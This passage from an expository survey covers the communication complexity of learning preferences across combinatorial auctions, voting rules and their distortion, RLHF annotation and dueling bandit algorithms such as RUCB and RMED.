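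The bound also implies that the number of comparisons must grow exponentially with $d$. In their set-up, a person comparing two outcomes can prefer the first, prefer the second or call them equal, so each answer conveys at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. For a method that never errs, the fooling set shows that the questioner may need more than 116,000 comparisons with 20 goals. With six goals, as in the heart transplant study, the same argument gives only 12.

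The people in this proof also have very strange preferences. They reject almost every outcome and approve of a few isolated ones, and the slightest change to one of those makes it worthless to them. The theorem shows that monotonicity alone does not guarantee that preferences can be elicited with little communication, but it does not show that any real person's preferences are this hard to elicit.

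### Which preferences are cheap to learn

Nisan and Segal also calculated how much less communication an auction needs if the auctioneer knows something about the bidders' valuations in advance. The table gives their results for two bidders and $m$ items.

| What the auctioneer knows | Finding the best split | Accepting a worse split |
|---|---|---|
| An extra item never hurts | At least $2^m - 1$ numbers | At least $\binom{m}{m/2}$ bits to guarantee more than half of the best total |
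| An item adds less value the more a bidder already has | At least $\binom{m}{m/2} - 1$ numbers | $2m$ numbers to guarantee half of the best total |
| All items are identical | At least $m$ numbers | On the order of $\log m$ bits to get within any fixed percentage of the best total |
| Raising one item's price never reduces demand for another | $m$ prices, to prove that a split is best | A number of bits polynomial in $m$ and $\log(1/\epsilon)$ to get within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the best total |

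The second row is discouraging because the exact problem remains exponentially hard even under the natural assumption of diminishing returns. The assumption does help with approximation. If the auctioneer hands out the items one at a time, each to the bidder who reports the larger gain from it, the total value is guaranteed to be at least half the best possible.

Blum and colleagues approached the problem from query learning, which studies how to identify an unknown function by asking for its value at chosen points, as value queries do. Unlike a learner, an auctioneer doesn't need to know the whole function, only the best split.

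Their example, adapted from Dana Angluin, has 40 shoes in 20 pairs and a bidder who will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a matching pair. She will also pay $1 for one particular bundle of 20 odd shoes, one from each pair. A learner who already knows about the pairs gains nothing by asking about a bundle that contains one. If he asks about a bundle without a pair, the answer is zero unless it is that particular bundle. There are $2^{20}$ ways to pick one shoe from each pair, so he needs about half a million questions on average to find it. An auctioneer with two such bidders can ignore the odd shoes and simply give each bidder a matching pair. Even if he doesn't know which shoes match, he can find out by asking about all 780 bundles of two shoes.

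The auctioneer can also manage with few questions if Alice wants only certain bundles and he knows which ones and what she would pay for each. If there are $k$ of them, $k + 1$ value queries to Bob are enough, even if Bob's valuation is arbitrary. The best split gives Alice either one of her bundles or nothing, so the auctioneer asks Bob what he would pay for the items left over after Alice gets each of her bundles, and for the whole lot.

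Blum and colleagues proved that an auctioneer who knows neither bidder's list may need $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{m})}$ value queries, even when each bidder wants only on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ bundles. The same bound holds for demand queries that price each item separately. The difficulty comes entirely from the form of the question, because the bidders could write out their lists, and ten bundles from 100 items take at most 1,000 bits. Lahaie and Parkes found another way around the bound in 2004, with a stronger demand query that lets the auctioneer quote prices for whole bundles.

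If no bundle on either list has more than about $\log m$ items, a polynomial number of questions is enough to find the best split, even when the lists are longer than any polynomial. Read-once valuations, which a formula can express while mentioning each item only once, are also learnable with polynomially many value queries. But computing the best split can be NP-hard even when the auctioneer knows two read-once valuations completely.

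Nisan and Segal thought communication was a more serious obstacle in practice than computation. When they wrote, software could find the best way to divide hundreds of items based on submitted bids, but simulations of elicitation had handled no more than about a dozen items.

### A weighted sum, tried on 26 people

Zilberstein and colleagues avoid the exponential bound by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the $d$ scores. Only the proportions between the weights affect the ranking, so there are $d - 1$ numbers to learn. They prove that learning these numbers to within an error of $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons. Their method needs on the order of $d^2\log^2(1/\epsilon)$, times a further logarithmic factor. An earlier method by Ge and colleagues comes closer to the lower bound, but the new method had 30% less error in simulations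 with noisy answers.

The method starts with every possible set of weights. If someone prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, it discards all the weights under which $y$ would score higher. It chooses the first 30 questions to cut through the middle of the remaining set. If the answers don't determine the weights, the method switches to a long list of candidate outcomes. In each round, it uses the person's answers to sort a random sample of the candidates, then removes every candidate that this order implies is worse than the best in the sample. Each round removes at least half of the candidates on average, and the last one left gives the person's weights.

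Earlier surveys on organ allocation usually asked which of two patients should come first, while this study asked participants to compare results for the whole system. In one example, the second option had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first, but also 95 fewer transplants. The 26 people who finished the survey, all recruited from academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. They gave the most weight to years of life gained per donor heart (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28), and the least to the distance the heart has to travel (0.04).

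Each participant then answered ten more random questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 76% of these answers, or 80% excluding the pairs that participants said were too close. Ignoring errors of up to 0.1 in utility raises the figure for all the answers to 91%. The mistakes were therefore mostly on close pairs, where noise would cause the most errors, although small departures from linearity would produce much the same pattern.

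As a further check, Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The best language model predicted 79.2% of the test answers, while the weighted sums predicted 82.3%. Each participant had ten test questions, so the difference is four answers out of 130. This suggests that a linear model gives up little accuracy compared with a language model, but it is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear.

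They averaged the participants' weights and used them to train an allocation policy. In a simulator using historical data from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of what a planner with perfect foresight could have, as measured by those weights. The current US rules achieved 66%, and a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%. The simple rule uses no elicited weights, so most of the improvement over the current rules required no survey, although the survey was needed to find out that these participants would value it so highly.

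## Voting rules: bits for an exact winner and for a good one, 2002 to 2020

Suppose a group of diners must choose one dish to share from a menu of 1,024. If a voting rule chooses the dish from their full rankings, each diner has to send 8,770 bits, because there are 1,024! possible rankings. If they name only their favourites, each sends 10 bits, but the group may end up with a different dish. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, worked out how much communication eleven common rules need.

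The count includes only the bits that voters send. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, argue that these bits matter more in practice than computing time, because a machine does the computing and people have to answer the questions. The table gives Conitzer and Sandholm's bounds on the total for $n$ voters and $m$ options, up to constant factors. The last column shows the average number of bits per voter that is enough for 1,024 options.

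| Rule | Which option wins | Lower bound | Upper bound | Bits per voter, 1,024 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The one with the most first places | $n\log m$ | $n\log m$ | 10 |
| Plurality with runoff | The majority's choice between the two with the most first places | $n\log m$ | $n\log m$ | 11 |
| Single transferable vote (STV) | The last one left after repeatedly dropping the one with the fewest first places | $n\log m$ | $n(\log m)^2$ | 46 |
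| Condorcet | The one that beats every other in a pairwise vote, if it exists | $nm$ | $nm$ | 2,045 |
| Approval | The one that the most voters find acceptable | $nm$ | $nm$ | 1,024 |
| Bucklin | The one that most voters place in their top $k$, for the smallest possible $k$ | $nm$ | $nm$ | About 2,050 |
| Cup | The winner of a knockout of pairwise votes | $nm$ | $nm$ | 1,023 |
| Maximin | The one whose worst pairwise result is best | $nm$ | $nm\log m$ | 8,770 |
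| Borda | The one with the most points, at $m-k$ points for each $k$th place | $nm\log m$ | $nm\log m$ | 8,770 |
| Copeland | The one with the most pairwise wins, with ties counting half | $nm\log m$ | $nm\log m$ | 8,770 |
| Ranked pairs | The one on top after accepting pairwise results from the most lopsided down, skipping any that would create a cycle | $nm\log m$ | $nm\log m$ | 8,770 |

Most of the protocols that need fewer bits are simple. A pairwise vote takes one bit per voter, and a knockout among 1,024 dishes takes 1,023 votes. To look for a Condorcet winner, the voters go through the menu once, keeping the winner of each vote, and then vote between the last remaining dish and each dish it has not yet faced.

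Frank (2011), in *Information and Representation in Computational Social Choice*, describes Conitzer and Sandholm's protocol for the Bucklin rule. Each voter first marks which dishes are in the top half of her ranking, which takes $m$ bits. The marks show whether any dish has a majority there, and so whether $k$ is above or below $m/2$. Voters then split only the relevant half, using $m/2$ bits, and keep halving until they find $k$. The total stays below $2m$ bits per voter. If voters instead read out their rankings from the top until some dish had a majority, each could have to name 513 dishes, at 10 bits apiece.

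### Why the Borda rule is expensive

A fooling set shows that Borda voters have to reveal a large part of their rankings. The voters come in pairs. In each pair, the first voter puts curry first and the other dishes in any order, and the second has the opposite ranking. Each pair therefore gives every dish a total of $m-1$ points. All the dishes tie, and we assume that ties go to curry.

If two such elections differ in the rankings of at least one pair, then the first voter of that pair ranks some dish, say soup, higher in one election than in the other. A third election can combine her ranking from the election where she ranks soup higher with everyone else's rankings from the other. Her pair now gives soup more than $m-1$ points but still gives curry exactly $m-1$, so curry loses. Such elections therefore form a fooling set, and each needs its own transcript.

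Each pair can have any of $(m-1)!$ rankings, so the voters must send at least

$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2\big((m-1)!\big)$$

bits. With 1,024 dishes that is about 4,380 bits per voter, half the length of a full ranking.

### The single transferable vote

Under STV, each voter first names her favourite. If no option has more than half the votes, the option with the fewest drops out, and only the voters who backed it name a new favourite from the remaining options. This repeats until some option has a majority.

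The protocol is cheap because few voters have to answer again. When $j$ options remain, the one in last place has at most $n/j$ votes, since the lowest score can't exceed the average. The number of follow-up answers is therefore at most

$$n\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{m-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{3}\right),$$

or about 6 per voter with 1,024 options. As options drop out, it takes fewer bits to name one of the rest, so the follow-ups add at most 36 bits to the original 10. These are averages, and a voter whose favourites keep finishing last will answer far more often. Everyone also has to stay available until the count ends, which de Panafieu and colleagues consider unrealistic for a large political election but possible for a small group. Many elections let voters rank only their first few choices. This avoids the follow-ups but doesn't guarantee the same winner.

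Conitzer and Sandholm could not rule out a protocol that needs no more communication than plurality, up to a constant factor. De Panafieu and colleagues have since ruled it out with a larger fooling set. Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and six voters, with ties going to the earlier letter. Two voters rank the candidates A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, one ranks them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. Each candidate starts with two votes, so C drops out. A and B then have three votes each, so A wins.

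There are 180 ways to distribute these ballots among the six voters, and A wins in all of them. Suppose one voter has the ballot B, C, A in the first distribution and C, A, B in the second. If we change only her ballot in the first distribution, C has three votes and B has one. B drops out, and C beats A by four votes to two. For any two of the 180 distributions, A loses in some mixture that takes each voter's ballot from one or the other. The voters therefore need at least $\log_2 180$ bits, which rounds up to 8.

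For larger elections, the same construction gives a lower bound on the order of $n(\log m)^2$, which matches the protocol up to a constant factor. With 1,024 candidates, the bound is about 33 bits per voter, compared with the protocol's 46. The proof requires a very large number of voters because it starts from elections in which every possible ranking appears equally often. With ten candidates, that takes 3.6 million voters, so a better protocol may exist for elections with few voters. De Panafieu and colleagues found the same growth rate when STV fills any fixed number of seats. For maximin, the gap of a factor of $\log m$ still seems to be open.

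### Knowing when to stop

An organizer may prefer to collect complete ballots one voter at a time and stop as soon as the remaining ballots can't change the result. This is easy to check under plurality. If the leader has 45 votes, the runner-up has 12 and 30 people have yet to vote, the organizer can stop.

In *Vote Elicitation*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved that under STV it is NP-complete to decide whether elicitation can stop, so there is probably no efficient method. A few late ballots can change which option drops out first and has its votes transferred, which can change every later round. For the other rules they studied, this check is easy, but deciding whom to ask is still NP-complete, even if the organizer has correctly guessed how everyone will vote. Plurality is again the exception, because the organizer can start with the expected winner's supporters.

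*Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation (2009)* shows that deciding when to stop can be computationally easier if the organizer gets one voter's whole ranking before moving on to the next, instead of asking many voters for small parts of theirs. Conitzer and Sandholm found that elicitation can also create new opportunities for strategic voting, because questions can leak information. A voter who knows that the organizer stops once the result is settled learns from being asked that the race is still open. They also showed how to restrict elicitation so that it doesn't create these opportunities.

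### Preferences with a known structure

If the dishes differ only in spiciness, each diner may have an ideal level and like dishes less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If the organizer knows the order of the dishes from mild to hot, he can learn a diner's full ranking with few comparisons. He first asks her to compare the two middle dishes, and her answer shows which half contains her favourite. Repeating this within the remaining half finds her favourite among 1,024 dishes in 10 questions. Each next dish in her ranking is the nearest remaining one on either the mild side or the hot side, so one comparison is enough to identify it.

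Finding a whole single-peaked ranking takes at most 1,032 comparisons, against at least 8,770 when any ranking is possible. The 1,032 is almost the minimum, since there are $2^{m-1}$ single-peaked rankings for a given order and counting them gives a lower bound of 1,023.

Finding a winner also takes fewer bits. Under STV, when a voter's favourite drops out, her new favourite is the nearest remaining option on one side or the other, so she can identify it with a single bit. De Panafieu and colleagues show that this reduces the total communication to the order of $n\log m$, about 16 bits per voter for 1,024 options.

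The 1,024 options could also be the possible outcomes of ten yes-or-no decisions. The group can then vote on one decision at a time, which requires only 10 bits from each voter. The textbook chapter *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* explains that this works well if everyone's preference on each decision depends only on decisions the group has already made. Otherwise, voters may not know how to answer, as when a diner has to choose between red and white wine before the group has chosen between fish and meat.

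Sequential votes can also produce very bad outcomes if people know each other's preferences and vote strategically. The chapter cites a theorem by Xia and colleagues for yes-or-no issues. With ten issues and at least 201 voters, there are preferences for which every voter ranks the winning outcome among the worst seven of the 1,024.

### Settling for a high score

The Borda proof relies on an exact tie among all the dishes, so a single ballot can change the winner, even though any dish would be a fine choice. Service and Adams (2012), in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, asked how many bits it takes to find an option that scores nearly as well as the winner.

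Finding a good option under the Borda rule takes fewer bits. Service and Adams divide each voter's ranking into equal segments, and the voter reports which segment each option is in. With $4/\epsilon$ segments, the protocol finds an option with at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the winner's points. Guaranteeing 90% takes 40 segments, so each voter sends 6 bits per option, or 6,144 bits for 1,024 options. Guaranteeing half takes 8 segments and 3,072 bits per voter.

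The total is on the order of $nm$ bits for any fixed $\epsilon$, which saves a factor of $\log m$. Service and Adams proved that any deterministic protocol that guarantees more than $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 71%) of the winner's score must use at least on the order of $nm$ bits. They conjecture that the same is true for any fixed share. Their bounds don't cover randomized protocols. An option chosen uniformly at random has, on average, at least half the winner's score, and voters don't need to send any bits.

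Approximation helps less with the Bucklin rule, where a lower score is better. Finding an option whose score is at most $\rho$ times the winner's takes at least on the order of $nm/\rho^2$ bits, so for any constant $\rho$ the number of bits grows at the same rate as for the exact winner. Much looser guarantees do save bits. If each voter names her top 31 out of 1,024 options, she sends about 310 bits. If some option is on a majority of the lists, the lists determine the exact winner. Otherwise, every option has a score between 32 and 1,024, so any of them is within a factor of 32 of the best. For the Copeland rule, Service and Adams proved a lower bound of order $nm$ on close approximations but found no protocol that matches it.

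### Aiming for total utility

Rankings don't record how strongly voters feel, so an option with a high Borda score can still leave many of them unhappy. Suppose 60 diners slightly prefer curry to soup, while 40 would hate the curry. Their rankings would be the same if the 60 strongly preferred curry and the 40 only slightly preferred soup. To measure the resulting loss, theorists assume each voter has nonnegative utilities that add up to 1 across the options. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to that of the option the rule chooses.

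Plurality has a distortion of at most $m^2$. Its winner has at least $n/m$ votes, and a voter's favourite is worth at least $1/m$ to her, so the winner's total utility is at least $n/m^2$. No option's total utility can exceed $n$.

Full rankings hardly improve on this. Suppose curry is everyone's second choice and each of the other dishes is the favourite of equally many voters. If the rule picks curry, it may be worth nothing to anyone, because voters may care only about their favourites. If the rule picks one of the other dishes, say soup, its supporters may like all the dishes equally, while the other voters split their utility evenly between their own favourites and curry. Curry's total utility is then about $m^2/2$ times soup's. With 1,024 dishes, no rule using full rankings can guarantee a factor below about 523,000, while plurality guarantees a factor of at most about 1,049,000. The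 extra 8,760 bits per voter can therefore improve the guarantee by a factor of only about two, because a ranking contains no information about how strongly voters prefer one dish to another.

In 2019, theorists proved that if everyone answers the same fixed question with at most $\log m$ bits, no deterministic way of choosing the winner can achieve a distortion below the order of $m^2$. Choosing a dish at random achieves a distortion of at most $m$ without asking anyone anything, because the utilities of all the dishes add up to $n$, so a random dish is worth $n/m$ on average and the best dish is worth at most $n$. If the questions are randomized too, fewer than $\log m$ bits are enough to bring the distortion below the order of $m$.

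Threshold rules use their bits to find out how strongly people feel. Each voter lists her top $t$ dishes with an approximate utility for each, and the dish with the highest reported total wins. Imagine first that the reported utilities are exact. Let $r_i$ be what voter $i$'s $t$th choice is worth to her, let $R$ be the sum of these values over all the voters, and let $W$ be the winner's reported total. The lists leave out some utility, but no dish can lose more than $R$ this way, because a dish that a voter leaves out is worth at most $r_i$ to her. Each voter reports at least $t\,r_i$ in all, so the reports add up to at least $tR$. The winner gets at least an average share of that, so $W \geq tR/m$. The true total of any dish is therefore at most

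$$W + R \leq \left(1 + \frac{m}{t}\right)W .$$

The distortion is at most $1 + m/t$. If voters round each utility down to a power of 1/2, the bound roughly doubles. With $m = 1{,}024$ dishes and lists of $t = 128$, each entry takes 10 bits for the name and 5 for the utility. The distortion is then at most about 18, and each voter sends 1,920 bits, less than a quarter of a full ranking. But this is harder for a diner than ranking, because she has to judge what share of her total utility comes from one dish among 1,024, and the guarantee depends on her getting this roughly right.

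A 2020 proof showed that to achieve a distortion of $d$, each voter must send on the order of $m/d$ bits if the questions are fixed in advance, and $m/d^3$ if they may be random, ignoring logarithmic factors. Threshold rules are therefore nearly the best possible for fixed questions. At $d = 10$, random questions reduce the number of bits required by a factor of about 100.

### When distance measures dissatisfaction

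Rankings do much better when people's preferences have a spatial structure. Suppose the diners are choosing a restaurant and each wants to walk as little as possible. The aim is to keep the total distance low, and distortion is now the total for the chosen restaurant divided by the lowest possible total. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2019) studies elections of this kind, in which voters and options are points in a space and voters rank the options from nearest to farthest.

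If at least half the diners prefer restaurant $a$ to restaurant $b$, the total distance to $a$ is at most three times the total to $b$. Each diner who prefers $a$ is at least $d(a,b)/2$ from $b$. At least half of the $n$ diners prefer $a$, so the total for $b$ is at least $n\,d(a,b)/4$. Switching from $b$ to $a$ adds distance only for the other diners, at most $d(a,b)$ each and $n\,d(a,b)/2$ in all, so the increase is at most twice the total for $b$.

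A Condorcet winner beats every other option in a pairwise vote, so its distortion is at most 3. If there is none, the Copeland rule still guarantees a distortion of at most 5, however many options there are. But Copeland is among the rules in the table that need the most communication, and Kempe notes that rules that need little, such as plurality, have no constant bound on distortion.

Plurality can choose a poor winner. Suppose all but one of the $m$ restaurants are on the same square, and each is the favourite of $n/m$ people who live there. The last restaurant is a mile away, and its $n/m$ supporters live halfway between it and the square. Every restaurant gets the same number of votes, so a tie-break can send everyone to the distant one. The total walking distance is then $2m-1$ times the total for a restaurant on the square, or 2,047 times with 1,024 restaurants. Kempe proved that this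 failure is partly due to how little voters communicate. If each voter sends a single message of $b$ bits about her ranking, any deterministic rule has a distortion of at least the order of $m/b$.

A random rule can avoid this bound with almost no communication. The organizer picks one diner at random, only she sends a message, naming her favourite restaurant in 10 bits, and everyone goes there. To reach that restaurant, any other diner could walk to the best restaurant, then to the chosen diner's home, then to her favourite. The last leg is no longer than the second, because her favourite is at least as close to her as the best restaurant. Averaged over the possible choices, the total distance is at most three times the minimum. This guarantee holds only on average, so an unlucky draw can still send everyone to a remote restaurant.

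### From voters to annotators

Many of the bit counts in the table come from having to consult every voter about the whole list to be sure of the exact winner. Developers who use RLHF also combine many people's judgements, but each annotator usually sees only a few of the possible responses, and the annotators are a sample of the larger population whose preferences the developers want to know.

Sampling voters greatly reduces the communication needed for an approximate result. An option's Borda score, as a share of the maximum, is the probability that a random voter prefers it to another option chosen at random. By a standard inequality, 738 independent answers are enough to estimate one option's share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the population's size. Sampling can't replace a full count when the exact winner depends on a single ballot, as in the Borda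 proof.

Noise increases the number of answers needed but doesn't necessarily change which option comes first. If each answer is wrong with a fixed probability of 25%, every share moves halfway towards 1/2. The order stays the same, but the differences halve, so it takes about 2,950 answers instead of 738. If annotators make more mistakes in favour of some responses, such as longer ones, the order can change, and collecting more answers won't correct it.

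The lack of information about intensity is as much of a problem with annotators as with voters. Even if every member of the population compared every pair of options without error, the developers would have only full rankings, and the example with curry as everyone's second choice would still apply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators' inconsistency supplies some of the missing information, and researchers have since used that model to bound the distortion of RLHF.

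## Dueling bandits: finding the best option from noisy comparisons, 2009 onward

A company with several methods for ranking search results wants to know which one its users like best. Users won't vote on the methods, but the company can mix the results of two methods into one list and see which method's results a user clicks on. Each click is a noisy pairwise comparison. Comparisons that include a poor method give users worse results, so the company must balance learning which method is best against serving its users well. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, turned this trade-off into a mathematical problem in 2009.

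The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which of several slot machines to play without knowing their payouts. In a dueling bandit problem, the gambler plays two machines at once and learns only which did better. In each round, the learner picks two of $K$ options, $i$ and $j$, and $i$ wins with probability $p_{ij}$. These probabilities form a fixed $K \times K$ matrix that the learner doesn't know, and each duel is independent of the others.

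If curry beats soup 55% of the time, the cause may be one diner who wavers or a stream of consistent diners, 55% of whom prefer curry. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so dueling bandit methods can't be used to distinguish noise from disagreement.

### Two ways to keep score

Assume for now that option 1 is a Condorcet winner, so it beats every other option more than half the time. Let $\Delta_{ij} = p_{ij} - 1/2$ be the gap between $i$ and $j$. The regret of a duel is the average advantage that the best option has over the two options in it:

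$$r = \frac{\Delta_{1i} + \Delta_{1j}}{2}.$$

Suppose a waiter brings each guest two small plates and asks which she prefers. He wants to keep his total regret over $T$ rounds low. A round's regret is the average of the two dishes' gaps, where a dish's gap is the best dish's probability of beating it minus 1/2. If curry is the best dish and beats soup 55% of the time, serving curry and soup has a regret of 0.025. Serving two plates of curry has no regret, but the waiter learns nothing from it. (Yue and colleagues add the two gaps instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure.)

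In the identification version of the problem, the goal is to name the best option with an error probability of at most $\delta$, using as few duels as possible. Every duel counts the same, however good or bad the two options are.

A method that suits one goal may not suit the other. Yue and colleagues consider three poor dishes that lose to the favourite almost every time but are nearly level with each other. If each duel among the three splits 50.5% to 49.5%, a tournament of the kind Feige and colleagues designed could use tens of thousands of duels to find the best of them. Guests would be served poor dishes throughout, even though a few duels against the favourite would have ruled out all three.

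### The inverse-square cost of a small gap

After $n$ duels between two dishes, the share that one has won typically differs from the true probability by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. To see a gap of $\Delta$, the waiter needs this error to be smaller than $\Delta$, so $n$ has to grow as $1/\Delta^2$. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. The observed share is off by $\Delta$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\Delta^2}$, so 95% confidence takes

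$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2\Delta^2} \approx \frac{1.84}{\Delta^2}$$

duels. For a 55% preference that is the same 738 answers as for estimating a Borda share to within 5 percentage points, and for a 51% preference it is about 18,400. The inequality is cautious, and a normal approximation suggests that the better dish will have a majority 95% of the time after about 270 and 6,800 duels, respectively.

A cleverer way of reading the answers would not change the inverse-square growth. The evidence that one answer provides against a 50-50 split is, on average, the Kullback-Leibler divergence

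$$d(p, \tfrac12) = p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln(2(1-p)) \approx 2\Delta^2 .$$

This is the limit of $1 - H(p)$ bits on what a noisy answer can carry, converted to natural logarithms.

Regret grows more slowly than the number of duels as the gap shrinks. Ruling out an option that trails the best by a gap $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ duels, but each duel adds only about $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is on the order of $1/\Delta$. Yue and colleagues gave a method whose expected regret is on the order of $(K/\Delta)\log T$, where $\Delta$ here is the gap between the two best options. It keeps a champion, duels it against the remaining options in turn, and discards options that look worse.

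They also proved that no method can improve on this order of growth in the worst case. Their hard cases are menus that differ only in which dish is best, and on each menu every better dish beats every worse one by the same gap $\Delta$. A waiter who wants low regret on all of them must put each dish through on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ duels, or he can't rule out the menu on which that dish is best.

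### One algorithm, step by step

The method of Yue and colleagues makes strong assumptions about the matrix and needs to know $T$ in advance. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, proposed an algorithm, RUCB, that needs only a Condorcet winner and can run indefinitely. For each pair of options that have met, it keeps an optimistic estimate of how often $i$ beats $j$:

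$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}} .$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of duels between them, $t$ is the current round and $\alpha$ is a constant above 1/2. Pairs that have not yet dueled get an estimate high enough to keep them in contention, and $u_{ii}$ is always 1/2. Each round has three steps.

1. The algorithm lists every option whose optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against all the others. It picks one of these at random as the champion $c$, or any option if the list is empty.
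2. It picks as challenger the option $j$ with the highest $u_{jc}$. The champion itself is a candidate, with a score of exactly 1/2.
3. The two options duel, and the algorithm updates the counts.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.51$ and soup has won 20 of its 100 duels with curry by round 1,000. Its optimistic estimate is 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39, which is below 0.5, so soup can't be champion. If it had won 40, the estimate would be 0.59 and soup could still be champion. In the second step, the bonus is added to the challenger's win rate instead. The champion therefore meets itself only when no rival has an optimistic estimate above 0.5 of beating it.

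To see why regret stays low, suppose the true probabilities lie within their confidence intervals and a champion $i$ meets a challenger $j$. The top of the interval for $p_{ij}$ is at least 1/2 because $i$ is champion. The bottom is at most $p_{i1}$, the probability that $i$ beats curry, because the algorithm chose $j$ over curry as the challenger. So the interval is at least as wide as the gap between $i$ and curry, $1/2 - p_{i1}$. Each duel between $i$ and $j$ narrows the interval, so the number of duels between them is at most about $4\alpha\ln t$ divided by the square of that gap.

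Adding this over all pairs gives a regret of order $K^2\log T$. In 2014 Zoghi and colleagues added a randomization step that reduced the regret to order $K\log T$. They tested the original version on up to 64 ways of ranking search results, with simulated users whose choices followed probabilities estimated from 4,000 comparisons per pair. Its regret was 5 to 10 times lower than that of Condorcet SAVAGE, one of the best earlier methods.

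### The regret nobody can avoid

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, found the exact constant in front of $\log T$. If there is a Condorcet winner, then

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{\log T} \;\geq\; \sum_{i \neq 1}\; \min_{j \in O_i}\; \frac{\Delta_{1i} + \Delta_{1j}}{2\,d(p_{ij}, \frac12)} .$$

The sum has one term for each option other than the winner, because the learner must rule out each of them. It can rule out $i$ by dueling it against any option in $O_i$, the set of options that beat $i$. The divergence $d(p_{ij}, \frac12)$ is the evidence from one duel between $i$ and $j$, so ruling out $i$ takes about $\log T / d(p_{ij}, \frac12)$ duels. The rest of the fraction is the regret of each duel, and the minimum corresponds to the opponent that rules out $i$ with the least total regret.

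The factor of $\log T$ comes from the need to make mistakes rare. A waiter who wrongly rules out the best dish will serve something worse for most of the $T$ rounds, so he must keep the probability of this mistake to about $1/T$. The amount of evidence he needs for that grows with $\log T$. The theorem applies to methods whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every matrix with a Condorcet winner. The condition is needed because a waiter who always serves curry has no regret when curry is the best dish.

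Komiyama and colleagues give a matrix for six ways of ranking search results on arXiv, the best of which beats the others between 54% and 61% of the time. For this matrix the bound is about $20.7\ln T$. Over a million rounds that is a regret of about 286, from roughly 11,000 informative duels. Picking pairs at random would incur a regret of 60,000. (The bound holds only as $T$ goes to infinity, so 286 is a guide and not a strict minimum.)

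Comparing a losing option with another loser can rule it out with less regret than comparing it with the winner. Suppose curry beats soup, salad and pasta 60% of the time each, while soup beats salad, salad beats pasta and pasta beats soup, each 90% of the time. The waiter can rule out soup by comparing it with curry, at a regret of about $2.5\ln T$, or with pasta, at about $0.27\ln T$. A duel between pasta and soup incurs twice the regret of one between curry and soup but provides 18 times as much evidence. Komiyama and colleagues designed an algorithm, RMED, that looks for such opponents, and it was the first to match the lower bound, including its constant.

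### Dropping the total order

The poor dishes in the last example form a cycle, so no ranking fits all four dishes, but this doesn't matter to a waiter who only wants to find the best dish. Komiyama and colleagues proved that their lower bound is the same for matrices with a total order, so knowing that an order exists does not change the bound.

Something similar happens without noise. If the waiter knows that there is a Condorcet winner, a knockout among $n$ dishes finds it in $n - 1$ questions. If there may be no winner, he must add the final check from the voting protocol, against the dishes that the survivor hasn't met. In a balanced knockout it has already beaten at least $\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor$ dishes, which brings the total to

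$$2n - \lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor - 2 .$$

For 100 dishes, that is 192 questions instead of 99. Balasubramanian and colleagues established this figure in 1997 and proved that no method can do better in the worst case, according to *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016). Procaccia rediscovered the result in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem* (2008).

Total orders are also less common in practice than Condorcet winners. Zoghi and colleagues found that, at every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets of their 64 ranking methods had a Condorcet winner, while the share with a total order fell quickly as the subsets grew. But the methods were closely related and judged on one task, so this is weak evidence of how often people who disagree about values would produce a Condorcet winner.

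### Weakening transitivity

Even when a ranking exists, it may reveal little about the size of the gaps between options. Suppose curry beats soup 70% of the time and soup beats salad 60% of the time. The literature has three versions of transitivity, which differ in what they imply about how often curry beats salad.

- Strong stochastic transitivity: curry beats salad at least 70% of the time, the larger of the two figures.
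- Medium (or moderate) stochastic transitivity: at least 60%, the smaller of the two.
- Weak stochastic transitivity: at least 50%.

Under a separate condition, the stochastic triangle inequality, the gap between curry and salad can't exceed the sum of the other two gaps, so curry beats salad at most 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both this condition and strong transitivity, and it gives curry a 78% win rate against salad.

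Real comparisons often violate strong stochastic transitivity. Among the six ranking methods on arXiv, the best beats the second 55% of the time and the second beats the fourth 55% of the time, but the best beats the fourth only 54% of the time. *Beat the Mean Bandit* allowed for such violations by adding a factor $\gamma$ that measures their severity, but its regret bound contains $\gamma^7$. In the experiment by Zoghi and colleagues with 64 ranking methods, $\gamma$ was 47.3, which multiplies the bound by about 530 billion. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) assumes only the weak version, the least that a global ranking requires.

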